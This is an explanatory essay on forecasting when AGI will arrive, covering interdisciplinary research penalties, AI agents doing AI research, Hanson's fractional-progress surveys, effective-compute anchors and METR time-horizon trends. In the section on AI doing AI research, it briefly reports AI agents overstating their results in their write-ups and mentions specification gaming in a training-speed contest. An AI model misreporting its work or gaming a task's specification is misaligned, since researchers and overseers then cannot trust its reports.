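Hill and colleagues found a substantial penalty even when outside events, including the COVID-19 pandemic, pushed or pulled researchers into new areas. They studied these events because researchers might otherwise change fields when their work is already going badly, and the move would then not explain their poor results. An independent reviewer, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data but thought that the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer might explain part of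 the pattern, and wanted more attention to the benefits of pivoting. Those benefits matter for AGI because a developer might accept a hundred failed attempts to import an idea if one of them solved the memory problem.

Interdisciplinary work can do well despite the pivot penalty, because a neuroscientist and an engineer can write a paper together without either moving far from what they know. *Sparking Scientific Creativity via LLM-Driven Interdisciplinary Inspiration* (Kargupta, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that each additional discipline is associated with about 20% more citations. But according to the same earlier research, only 5% of work across fields involves close collaboration between fields that aren't neighbours.

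### A project that needs three sciences

Suppose AGI needs neuroscience, engineering and learning theory, and it takes five years to reach the frontier of each. One person would need fifteen years to learn all three. Three specialists could finish in five, but would then have to learn enough about one another's work to cooperate. The number of pairs of people who might need to understand each other grows faster than the team, from three pairs in a team of three to 435 in a team of thirty.

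Managers can avoid most of those conversations by dividing the project into parts with clear boundaries. This is harder at the start, when nobody knows how the parts will fit together. The pivot penalty also suggests that neuroscientists who move into AI will, on average, do less influential work than if they had stayed in neuroscience, at least for a while.

AI companies have the money to make combining fields easier. They can hire specialists from several fields, put them in the same building and pay them while they learn. Shared code also helps, since a neuroscientist can now train a network with a standard software library without working through the mathematics of backpropagation. In Jones's model, a growing number of researchers can sustain progress even though each contributes less.

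Often a field needs to borrow only one idea from another, and only once. After Fukushima based a network design on recordings from the visual cortex of cats, engineers could use convolution without knowing any neuroscience. Some people already know both fields. Demis Hassabis, for instance, earned a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience before co-founding DeepMind in 2010.

If neuroscientists and AI researchers had never exchanged ideas, a delay of five to ten years would be plausible, because a doctorate takes about five years and useful results often take longer. They have exchanged ideas for decades, so a delay of a few years seems more realistic for one missing idea. This is a rough judgement, since neither the patent data nor the pivot penalty measures such a delay directly. Developers would also do other necessary work during those years, so AGI could be delayed by less than that.

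### AI that has read every field

A language model's training data includes both neuroscience and engineering, so it doesn't have to specialize in one. In the same talk, Jones describes creativity as combining existing things in new ways and argues that AI has an advantage because it has a much broader set of ingredients. His example is GNoME, a DeepMind system that combines chemical elements into possible new materials. It proposed about ten times as many stable materials as people already knew of.

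Having more ideas to combine also makes it harder to choose among the combinations. A thousand ideas can form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, and most of these will be useless, so researchers need some way to decide which are worth trying. Weak steps in the research can still delay the work that follows.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) centre their economic account in *AI in Science* on this search through combinations. They divide research into generating questions, generating ideas, designing something to test, and testing it. They then multiply the productivity of each stage to get the productivity of science. If AI made a team ten times as productive at generating ideas and nothing else changed, its output would rise tenfold. But if the extra ideas left the team only a fifth as productive at testing, its output would only double.

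Agrawal and colleagues expect human judgement to remain indispensable for some of this work, especially where data are scarce. But they assume this will hold for about ten years and don't derive it from their model. Since they define AGI as including the equivalent of human judgement, the assumption already rules out AGI in that period, so a forecaster can't use their account as evidence that AGI is more than ten years away.

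AI could also filter out too much, making ideas harder to combine. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain* (Mi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models a world in which AI condenses existing knowledge and people use the condensed version to come up with new ideas. People are overwhelmed if they have too much to read, but miss useful facts if they have too little. Between these extremes, the model has a range that Mi and colleagues call the "AI trap", where faster progress in AI makes researchers less productive.

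The trap depends on the assumption that only people can take the final creative step. *AI and the Research Team* (Fourie, 2026) gives reasons to doubt this, at least in mathematics. In January 2026, an AI system produced a computer-checked proof that settled one of Paul Erdős's open problems. By the end of June, a public list recorded dozens of open problems that AI had fully resolved. If AI can take the final step, what a person has time to read matters much less.

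### How scientists have changed since 2022

If AI makes it easier to work across fields, scientists should have started doing more of it. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) looked for this change in the publication records of 775,323 scientists. It sorted papers into 26 fields and projected the 2011–2022 trend forward to 2025.

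| Measure | 2022 | 2025 | 2025 if the earlier trend had continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields in which the average scientist published that year | 2.3 | 2.8 | About 2.4 |
| Share of scientists who published in a field new to them | 30.4% | 35.5% | About 29% |

Scientists also moved a little further from their own earlier work. On a 0-to-1 scale like the one Hill and colleagues used, but based on fields instead of journals, the average pivot fell from 0.236 in 2011 to 0.226 in 2022, then rose to 0.242 in 2025.

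Two other results fit the idea that AI is taking over some of the work of colleagues from other fields. Zheng and colleagues estimated how much of each paper resembled AI-assisted writing. Among scientists whose papers contained a lot of such writing, the range of fields they published in depended less on the range of their collaborators' fields, and this link weakened further after 2022. Co-authors also began to share fewer roles, which may mean each person could handle a separate part of the project with less help.

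But the study is descriptive, so it can't show that AI caused any of this. Scientists who used more AI-assisted writing were already working in more fields before 2023, although the gap then widened. Remote collaboration after the pandemic and changes in funding may also have contributed. The sample is mainly biomedical, so it includes few people building AGI. It is also limited to scientists with at least three papers in a biomedical archive between 2023 and 2025. People who publish more tend to appear in more fields, but the increase remained after Zheng and colleagues accounted for the number of publications.

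Established scientists changed direction the most, while the average pivot of junior scientists hardly changed. If lack of knowledge were the main obstacle, junior scientists should have gained more from AI, because they generally know less. Zheng and colleagues suggest that junior scientists specialise because funders and promotion committees reward a recognisable line of research. AI can explain an unfamiliar field to them, but it doesn't change that incentive.

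The study also doesn't show whether the new work is good. If AI is really making it easier to change fields, the pivot penalty should have become less steep since 2023, after getting steeper for decades. That would be stronger evidence than a rise in the number of fields, since AI also makes it easier to write a mediocre paper on an unfamiliar subject.

FQxI's *Risky Business*, an article about caution in science, reports less encouraging results from a *Nature* study in which James Evans and colleagues examined 41 million papers. Authors who used AI published more than three times as many papers as those who did not, but AI tools favoured established fields over new ideas. Zheng and colleagues, however, found that papers had spread more evenly over some 3,000 topics since 2022. The two studies covered different papers and made different comparisons, so it is unclear whether AI is making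 science as a whole broader or narrower.

If AI helps researchers cover more fields alone, they might need fewer colleagues. Fourie followed 2,279 lead researchers and their 36,186 preprints to the end of 2025. He detected no difference in how team sizes changed between researchers whose work AI could more easily take over and those who do more physical work, such as running experiments.

It was probably too early to find one. Fourie cites a survey from early 2026 in which only 20% of quantitative social scientists regularly used coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs by themselves. Most of the increase in use had come since late December 2025, and teams form long before their papers appear.

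Teams may grow before they shrink. If AI makes work cheaper, a laboratory can take on more of it, and may need more people for the tasks AI can't yet do. In one version of Fourie's model, AI does a task for a tenth of what a person would cost, and teams grow until AI does about 93% of the tasks, then shrink. Fourie's central forecast is that team size will peak in 2028 in fields such as number theory, where AI could in principle do all the work.

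### Tests of joining ideas across fields

*IDRBench* (Shen, de Sousa and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether language models can recognise a good combination of ideas. Experts identified 335 recent papers that joined ideas from different disciplines, along with the earlier papers that supplied those ideas. The models saw pairs of earlier papers and judged whether combining them was promising. About ten random pairs were included for every pair that had actually been combined.

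The best of the ten models scored 0.81 out of 1 without worked examples and 0.86 with three, on a measure that penalises both missed pairs and false alarms. Models trained to reason at length scored lower, between 0.25 and 0.56 without examples. In another test, the models had to find a paper's true partner in a list of 30. They scored between 0.45 and 0.66, where always ranking the right paper second would score 0.5.

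These scores probably understate what AI can do now, since the models included GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which are far behind the best systems of late 2026. However, the test is easier than real research in one important way, because the models only had to recognise a good pair they were given. Answers are also scored against combinations that people have already published, so a brilliant pairing that nobody had tried would count as a mistake.

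When models have to find the combination themselves, they draw on other disciplines more readily than people do, but Kargupta and colleagues note that they often do so superficially. To address this, they have a model break a problem into questions, check which of these the problem's own field has left unsolved, and restate them without jargon. For example, "How should a system decide when to defer to a human?" becomes a question about when anyone should exercise control or hold back, which psychologists and sociologists may have studied. The model then searches those fields and translates what it finds into terms that suit the original problem.

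This procedure raised novelty ratings by 21% and insightfulness ratings by 16%. Ratings of an idea on paper don't show whether it would work, but the improvement suggests that the earlier models contained more knowledge of other fields than they were using, and needed a better search method.

People also have to judge what the models give them. Hayati, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research*, observed 15 interdisciplinary researchers who used ChatGPT, including its research mode, for one to two weeks in mid-2025. ChatGPT was good at introducing the vocabulary and background of their second field, but they were least able to spot its errors there. They could check its output in their main field, where they needed it less. With only 15 participants and older models, the study can't show how common or serious this problem is, but anyone who relies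 on AI in place of a colleague from another field is likely to face it.

This obstacle is smaller in mathematics and programming, because a computer can check a proof or run a program. A claim about how the hippocampus stores memories is harder to check. Developers could build the proposed mechanism into a network and measure whether the network's memory improves, without settling whether the hippocampus works that way.

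### AI doing AI research

AI companies already use their own systems for research, which could bring AGI sooner whether or not AGI requires knowledge of many fields. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

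A doubling in seven months is fast, especially if researchers have started to hand over harder tasks. But the tasks are mostly engineering within one field, and people still choose the projects. Fortune (2026) reported in September that people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully in four to eight hours.

Anthropic makes a stronger claim about its own systems. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, it said in June that Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, and that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. This leaves open who will come up with the next major change. If AGI needs another idea as important as the transformer, faster incremental work will help to test that idea but may not produce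 it.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as one people had recently published. In the published method, a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen it. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the published method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the published method, so their scores are weaker evidence of their ability to invent.

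Kirgis and colleagues found a similar weakness in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents two research questions that people had already investigated in unpublished work, then asked those researchers to review the agents' work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both results. A second model with different supporting software failed in the same ways.

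Both tests were small, since the first covered one method and the second covered two questions. There are also some signs of improvement. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image-recognition network as quickly as possible. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly made small adjustments, such as shortening the training schedule. Claude Fable introduced a new idea, which is a much smaller step than inventing a new kind of network but goes beyond tuning somebody else's solution.

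None of these tests of AI research required the agents to combine distant fields. The agents in Epoch AI's test failed to match an idea from within machine learning, which they knew extremely well, so their problem was not a lack of broad knowledge. Knowing many fields makes it easier to look up a mechanism, translate its terms and write the code to try it. Producing a new idea that combines two fields also requires judging which problem matters and which resemblance is more than superficial, and the evidence that AI can do this is much weaker.

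The difference affects how far a forecaster should move the date. Suppose someone expects AGI in twelve years: three for combining fields, five for engineering and four for finding new ideas, one after the other. If AI halves the time for combining fields, AGI arrives a year and a half earlier. Halving the engineering time as well saves another two and a half years. Finding new ideas still takes four years unless AI learns to do that too.

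A version of Epoch AI's test with a cross-field method would help settle how much of that last part AI can do. Researchers could choose a recent machine learning advance that came from neuroscience, make sure the model had never seen it, and give the model the neuroscience papers behind it, mixed in with thousands of irrelevant ones. If the model found the connection and made it work, forecasters would have good reason to cut the time they allow for new ideas as well as for combining fields.

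## Researchers' estimates of progress in their own subfields

A forecaster could estimate how many years to allow for engineering and new ideas by asking the people who do that work how far they have come. In 2012, the economist Robin Hanson, who was an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, began asking researchers what share of the distance to human-level ability their subfield had covered in the previous twenty years. He published the answers in *AI Progress Estimate*, a blog post he added to until 2017.

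An answer to this question is called a fractional-progress estimate. A specialist in machine translation may have little idea when AGI will arrive, but has watched machine translation develop for twenty years. If AGI depends on many subfields, asking specialists in each about the progress they have seen seems like a sensible way to account for breadth.

### From a fraction to a date

Suppose a subfield covers a fraction *f* of the distance in *T* years and keeps going at the same pace. The whole distance takes *T*/*f* years, so:

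years left = *T*/*f* − *T*

If a researcher estimates that their subfield has come 5% of the way in twenty years, the whole distance would take 20/0.05 = 400 years at that rate, leaving 380. An estimate of 10% leaves 180 years, and 20% leaves 80. Few people could say confidently whether their subfield has come 5% or 10% of the way, but the difference changes the forecast by 200 years.

Hanson first asked a few longtime researchers the question at a 2012 conference on uncertainty in AI. They roughly agreed with his own guess of 5–10% and had noticed no acceleration. He concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates, and maybe a great many centuries. Over the next five years he asked other researchers he met at conferences, workshops and private events. The fourth column of the table applies the formula to their answers.

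| Who answered, and when | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Years left at a constant pace | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference attendees, 2012 | Probability in AI | 5–10% | 180–380 | None noticeable |
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 380 | None noticeable |
| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | 180 | None noticeable |
| Wendy Hall, 2013 | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Over 1,980 | No answer |
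| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Natural language processing | 20% | 80 | No answer |
| Boi Faltings, 2013 | Constraint satisfaction | Past human level at the start | 0 | No answer |
| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Over 1,980 | Faster |
| Timothy Meese, 2014 | Early vision in humans | 5% | 380 | Slower |
| Francesca Rossi, 2015 | Constraint reasoning | 10% | 180 | Slower |
| Margaret Boden, 2015 | None in particular | 5% | 380 | No answer |
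| David Kelley, 2015 | Big data analysis | 5% | 380 | Faster in the last 2–3 years |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Constraint satisfaction | At human level at the start | 0 | No answer |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Language | 10% | 180 | Faster in the last 5 years |
| Jeff Legault, 2016 | Robotics | 5% | 380 | Faster in the last 5 years |
| Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 | No answer |

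Constraint satisfaction means finding values that obey a set of rules, as in making a school timetable with no clashes. Peter Norvig of Google agreed with Faltings and Cardie but gave no percentages. He said that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years, but that AI still had far to go on deeper question answering.

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (2020) reports that these answers imply a median wait of 372 years from 2020, which puts human-level AI in 2392. The table gives the same median if the two answers on constraint satisfaction count as zero years and the conference attendees count as one answer in the middle of their range. The median of the fifteen answers is then Mitchell's, which implied a wait of 380 years from 2012, or 372 from 2020. Without the two zeros, the median would be 374 years. It changes so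 little because five people gave the same round number, so its stability doesn't show that the estimates are accurate.

Reading 2392 as a date for AGI also assumes that AGI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. AI Impacts acknowledges that a few subfields might be enough, and that some important ones may not exist yet. If AGI required every subfield in the table, it would not arrive until Husfeldt's reached human level in almost 4,000 years, but if any one were enough, constraint satisfaction would have produced AGI by the 1990s. The forecast therefore depends much more on which subfields are necessary than on the exact percentages.

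Some of these subfields may not be necessary for artificial general intelligence. Meese studies human vision, so his 5% may describe how well scientists understand it rather than how well machines see.

### The same question in a larger survey

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked machine-learning researchers a similar question. Each researcher named the area they had worked in longest and gave the number of years. They then considered where the area was when they started, where it stood at the time of the survey, and where it would have to be for software to have "roughly human level abilities" at the tasks it studies. Finally, they estimated what percentage of the distance from the first point to the last the area had covered.

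AI Impacts used 107 of the 111 answers, excluding any that put progress at 100% or more. The median wait was 36 years from 2020, or until 2056. The median answer to the survey's direct question about HLMI was 40 years from 2016, which is also 2056. The 36-year wait is a tenth of the wait from Hanson's survey.

Hanson suggested that his survey implied a longer wait because he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their subfield. AI Impacts therefore grouped its respondents' answers by experience.

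| Time in the subfield | People | Median wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 years |
| 10 years or more | 38 | 86 years |
| 20 years or more (also in the row above) | 8 | 142 years |

Experience seems to explain part of the difference, although eight people is a very small group. The choice of subfields may explain some of the rest, since Hanson included analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, which nobody named in the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers.

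Experienced researchers may have given percentages close to everyone else's, so their longer forecasts don't necessarily mean that they think AI is much harder. Someone with exactly five years in a subfield who answers 15% gets a wait of 24 years from 2020, while someone with exactly twenty years who answers 12% gets 142 years. If everyone feels that their area has come about an eighth of the way since they joined it, the formula gives the longest waits to those who joined earliest.

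The medians fit two explanations. Both groups could be right if most of the progress was recent, because then they all watched it happen. They could also be choosing a modest number because they have no way to measure the distance.

When AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2023, time in the field had no significant effect on their direct forecasts for HLMI. The comparison included only about 200 people, but it suggests that experience affects the extrapolated date more than it affects what researchers expect. The 2023 survey also repeated the question about fractions, and the median wait fell to 19 years. At a constant pace, the 40-year wait from 2016 would have shrunk only to 33. Different people answered the two surveys, so the comparison is imperfect, but the larger drop is what one would expect if progress had sped up.

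AI Impacts also compared people who named a broad area, such as "machine learning", with people who named a narrow one, such as "robotics". The broad answers implied a median wait of 32 years and the narrow ones 44. This is odd, because machine learning as a whole should reach human level only once each of its parts has. People who named a broad area may have been thinking of its best-known successes rather than of subfields such as robotics.

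The twelve-year gap may also be unreliable. The published group sizes, 69 and 70, total 139, but there were only 107 usable answers. Either one of the sizes is wrong or some people are in both groups.

### What happens if progress speeds up

In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said their area had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it. The formula does not account for this reported acceleration, which can greatly change the forecast date.

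Suppose a subfield covers 5% of the distance to human level in twenty years, but its pace doubles every five years. If the first five years contribute one unit of progress, the next three periods contribute 2, 4 and 8, for a total of 15. Since 15 units are 5% of the distance, the whole distance is 300. The next four periods contribute 16, 32, 64 and 128, which brings the total to 255 after another twenty years. The period after that would contribute 256 units, so the remaining 45 take about a year. The subfield therefore reaches human level after about 21 more years, compared with 380 if it kept covering 5% every twenty years.

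More generally, if the pace doubles every *d* years, total progress after *t* years is proportional to 2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup> − 1. Setting the progress after *T* years equal to a fraction *f* of the whole gives:

years left = *d* × log<sub>2</sub>(1 + (2<sup>*T*/*d*</sup> − 1)/*f*) − *T*

In the example, this is 5 × log<sub>2</sub>(301) − 20, or 21.2 years. The table shows the years left for other cases, all after twenty years of work.

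| Pace of progress | 5% covered | 10% covered | 20% covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 380 | 180 | 80 |
| Doubles every 20 years | 68 | 49 | 32 |
| Doubles every 10 years | 39 | 30 | 20 |
| Doubles every 5 years | 21 | 16 | 11 |

If the pace doubles every twenty years, the second decade brings only 41% more progress than the first. Someone recalling what a subfield could do in 1992 might easily miss a difference of that size, but this acceleration cuts the wait from 380 years to 68. A report of "no noticeable acceleration" therefore only weakly supports a forecast of several centuries.

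The 21-year figure requires a much larger change in pace. A pace that doubles every five years brings four times as much progress in the second decade as in the first, and the people Hanson asked in 2012 would surely have noticed that. The figure fits better with an acceleration that began around the time they answered. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists four reports of acceleration, all from 2014 to 2016, and three of those respondents said it had happened in the previous few years. Deep learning was spreading through AI at the time. But Meese and Rossi reported a slowdown in 2014 and 2015, and an acceleration can also end, for instance if spending on computers stops growing.

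The distance to human level also has no natural unit. A speech-recognition program might get 80% of words wrong and, ten years later, 40%, while people get 5% wrong. In percentage points, it has covered 40 of the 75 between its starting error rate and the human one, or 53%, and at the same pace the rest would take about nine years. But it has halved its error rate only once, and getting from 40% to 5% takes three more halvings. If each takes ten years, human level is thirty years away. The simple percentage makes human level look too close in this case, but too far away where early improvements look tiny and later ones look large, as with an investment that earns compound interest.

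The pace of progress that researchers saw depended partly on the price of computation, which for decades fell roughly tenfold every eight years. If both the pace and this price trend continued for 372 years, computation would become about 10<sup>46</sup> times cheaper, which is beyond physical limits. Critics find it absurd that AI would need anything close to that much computation, since evolution produced human intelligence with far less. Someone who believes that progress is limited mainly by new ideas could reply that cheaper computation wouldn't help much, but would then need a separate reason to expect new ideas to keep coming at the old pace.

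### Why specialists give long estimates

Kurzweil calls the habit of underestimating future progress "scientist's pessimism". In his 2011 reply to Allen and Greaves, he argued that researchers are so absorbed in the next set of problems that they can't take seriously a description of their technology ten generations later. He recalled that more than thirty years earlier, chip engineers were struggling to shrink features from ten microns to five, and most thought features smaller than one micron were a crazy idea. By 2011 Intel was starting to use features of 0.022 microns.

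His other example was the Human Genome Project. By Kurzweil's account, halfway through the planned fifteen years the project had collected only 1% of the genome. Hanson's formula would have implied more than 700 more years of work. But output was roughly doubling every year, and seven doublings turn 1% into 128%, so the project finished about seven years later.

Both examples involve a quantity that engineers could count and that was already growing exponentially. Nobody has a similar count for analogical reasoning. And Kurzweil chose his examples after the pessimists had turned out to be wrong. Specialists have also been too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

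Yudkowsky offers a different explanation in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He thinks researchers judge how far away AGI is by how hard it is to get results with their present tools. They spend long hours adjusting a system to make it do anything impressive, and they see its stupid mistakes every day. But future researchers will have different tools, which could make today's hard problems easy. Yudkowsky points out that in 1901, two years before the Wright brothers' first powered flight, a discouraged Wilbur Wright told his brother that such flight was fifty years away.

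If Kurzweil is right, a forecaster should move specialists' estimates earlier. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't support that change. He notes that people also said "fifty years" when the technology really was that far off, so the feeling that a result is remote is poor evidence that it is either near or far.

Long estimates can also reflect real knowledge. The most impressive demonstration Hanson saw at the 2012 conference was a program that described short videos in sentences. Human judges rated 26.7% of its sentences as true and 7.9% as describing something important in the video. Hanson still thought this was a good result because he knew how hard the problem was. An outsider who saw only a few successful examples might have thought the problem was nearly solved. But knowing how hard the problem was for 2012 methods was little help in predicting when better methods would arrive. Current models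 describe videos far more accurately, largely because of general training methods that also work for text and still images.

The definition of a subfield can make progress look slow too. Hanson asked people to judge each subfield as researchers had defined it twenty years earlier. This was reasonable, because researchers tend to abandon problems they can't solve and redefine their field around its successes. But it also means that old approaches still count as part of the subfield. In the early 1990s, much of knowledge representation consisted of writing facts and rules in a formal language that a program could reason with. Language models now answer questions on almost any subject without anyone having formalized their knowledge this way. Shanahan's subfield has made a lot of progress if its goal was to give machines usable knowledge, but much less if its goal was a complete set of formal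 rules.

Progress in a subfield can also come from outside it, where its specialists are least likely to foresee it. Hall's estimate of under 1% for computer-assisted training came after twenty years of purpose-built teaching software. Developers later built language models for general use, and these could explain a physics problem in several ways and respond to a student's particular confusion. In a 2025 trial at Harvard, Kestin, Miller and colleagues found that physics students learned more, in less time, from a tutor built on a language model than in a well-designed class. This result from one university course doesn't prove that machines can generally teach as well as people, but it would have been hard to predict from the history of teaching software.

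Because language models are a shared cause of progress in many subfields, averaging the subfields' separate histories counts the same missing advance several times.

### The estimates in 2026

Cardie answered 20% for language, the highest figure from anyone whose subfield had not already reached human level. At a constant pace, that implied human-level ability in 2093. Three years later, Kautz answered 10% for roughly the same subfield, which implied 2196.

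As of late 2026, language models can translate between major languages, summarise long documents and answer difficult questions about them, often as well as skilled people. This covers most of what researchers in 1993 wanted from natural language processing, including the deeper question answering that Norvig thought was still far off. The models still make mistakes that a careful reader would not, and they are weaker in languages with little written text, but human-level performance on these tasks no longer looks seventy years away.

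Cardie may well have judged the first twenty years correctly. If AI reached human-level language ability around 2026, the subfield covered the remaining 80% in thirteen years instead of eighty, which fits a pace that doubled about every six years. The mistake would then lie in Hanson's assumption of a constant pace, which was not part of Cardie's answer.

Todd found that forecasts for AI as a whole have also underestimated the pace of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* mentions an earlier study in which domain experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests of mathematics, exam knowledge and reading.

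Mitchell's estimate for analogical reasoning is harder to score. Mitchell had worked on Copycat, a program that solves puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what should ijk change to?" In 2023 Webb, Holyoak and Lu found that GPT-3, a general language model, matched or beat college students on several kinds of analogy, including puzzles like these. Lewis and Mitchell replied in 2024 that the GPT models they tested did much worse when the puzzles used a scrambled alphabet, while people still did well. Those models are now several generations old. The dispute is about how general the ability is, and it began only eleven years into a supposed 380-year wait.

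Dollar's low estimate for robotic grasping has held up better, and it seems to have reflected a real difficulty. Robots now pick many kinds of goods in warehouses, and companies train neural networks to turn camera images and spoken instructions into movements. But no robot can go into an unfamiliar kitchen and handle the eggs, wet plates and plastic bags as reliably as an ordinary adult. Developers have much less data on grasping than on language, and a robot has to control forces that a camera can't detect.

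The estimates were also partly right about which abilities would take longest. Language had one of the highest percentages and advanced quickly, while grasping had one of the lowest and is still well behind. Tutoring is an exception, so the ranking is only a rough guide, but it is more useful than the dates. A forecaster can use the ranking to look for the ability likely to take longest, then study that subfield's recent progress directly.

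The date of human-level grasping remains very uncertain, even given the acceleration that Dollar noticed. If the subfield had covered exactly 1% of the distance by 2014, it would reach human level around 3994 at a constant pace, or around 2047 if the pace doubled every five years. If AGI is defined to include physical work, the choice between those assumptions could determine the whole forecast.

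## Forecasts from aggregate trends, and what they can miss

A forecaster who distrusts specialists' estimates of their own subfields can measure AI as a whole instead. The forecaster chooses a quantity that rises as AI improves, decides what value of it would amount to AGI, and extends the trend in past measurements to that value. This doesn't require listing the fields involved, because the trend already includes the benefits of their contributions. These might include a neuroscientist's idea that improves networks, better chips, cleaner data, and many small improvements unknown outside the laboratories. Some contributions come earlier than expected and others later, and the forecaster relies on these surprises averaging out.

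### Computing power adjusted for better algorithms

One such series starts with the number of arithmetic operations developers use to train the largest models. Forecasters then adjust this number for better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the operations, they count it as a doubling of computing power. They call the adjusted number effective compute.

Epoch AI, which keeps a public record of training runs, estimated in 2024 that the computation used in the largest runs had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, doubling about every five and a half months. It estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers now publish few of these figures, so estimates for later models are rougher. Ho and colleagues estimated a 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency from 2012 to 2023, which equals 2.5 times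 a year. Gundlach and colleagues' lower total equals 2.1 times a year. Multiplying 4.5-fold annual growth in computation by a 2.5-fold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency gives combined growth of about 11 times a year, or a doubling every 3.4 months.

The series has no natural value that marks AGI. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, took possible values from biology, which she called biological anchors. The lowest was the computation a human brain does between birth and adulthood, about 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The highest was all the computation that animals' nervous systems did during evolution, about 10<sup>41</sup>. The others fell in between, and all assumed the algorithms of 2020. Cotra's median date for AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did was around 2050. In 2022 she moved it to 2040.

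For example, suppose the threshold is 10<sup>33</sup> operations, near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale. After five years of better algorithms, each of Grok 4's operations is worth about 100 from 2020, so it used the equivalent of 5 × 10<sup>28</sup>. The threshold is about 20,000 times higher. At a growth rate of 11 times a year, reaching it takes log(20,000)/log(11), or about four years, which gives 2029.

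| Threshold, with 2020 algorithms | Doubling every 3.4 months | Doubling every 5.2 months from mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Passed by 2022 | Passed by 2022 |
| 10<sup>33</sup> operations | 2029 | 2031 |
| 10<sup>41</sup> operations | 2037 | 2043 |

The slower column covers the case where the largest runs only double in size each year. Growth has to slow to something like this rate eventually, because cheaper chips account for only part of it and budgets can't keep multiplying.

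These dates are much earlier than Cotra's, partly because she expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed every two or three years, while the later estimates imply every nine to eleven months. But the threshold matters more than how fast algorithms improve, and little evidence supports any particular threshold. Google's language model PaLM passed the lowest anchor in 2022 without being AGI, though Cotra had given that anchor little weight.

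The threshold also includes an assumption about breadth. A forecaster who sets it at a particular number of operations assumes that developers could train every ability AGI needs with that much effective compute. If one ability depends on an idea nobody has had, effective compute can pass the threshold without AGI arriving.

### The length of task AI agents can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures ability more directly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses their successful times to estimate how long each task takes a person. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as:

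chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

Here *t* is the time a person needs and *b* controls how quickly success falls on longer tasks. When *t* equals *h*, the agent's chance of success is one half, so *h* is its 50% time horizon. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the task rather than how long the agent works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The human times are for a capable newcomer to the project, who would be slower than someone already familiar with it.

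METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time for AI time horizons of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 (with a confidence interval of 107 to 161) and 89 days since 2024, so progress seems to have sped up. But METR had just enlarged its task set from 170 to 228. The estimate since 2023 was 165 days with the old set, and the change of tasks alone accounts for much of the drop to 131. The estimated pace of overall AI progress therefore depends somewhat on which tasks are used to measure it.

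By spring 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) says that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

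Suppose a forecaster decides that AGI will have arrived when agents succeed half the time at tasks that take a person a working year, or 2,000 hours. That is 50 times a 40-hour week, so the horizon has to double about 5.6 times (log<sub>2</sub> 50). The arrival date then depends on how long each doubling takes, starting from GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Horizon reaches 2,000 hours |
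|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's trend since 2024 | January 2028 |
| 110 days | The 3.6 months reported in November 2026 | May 2028 |
| 131 days | METR's trend since 2023 | September 2028 |
| 196 days | METR's trend since 2019 | September 2029 |

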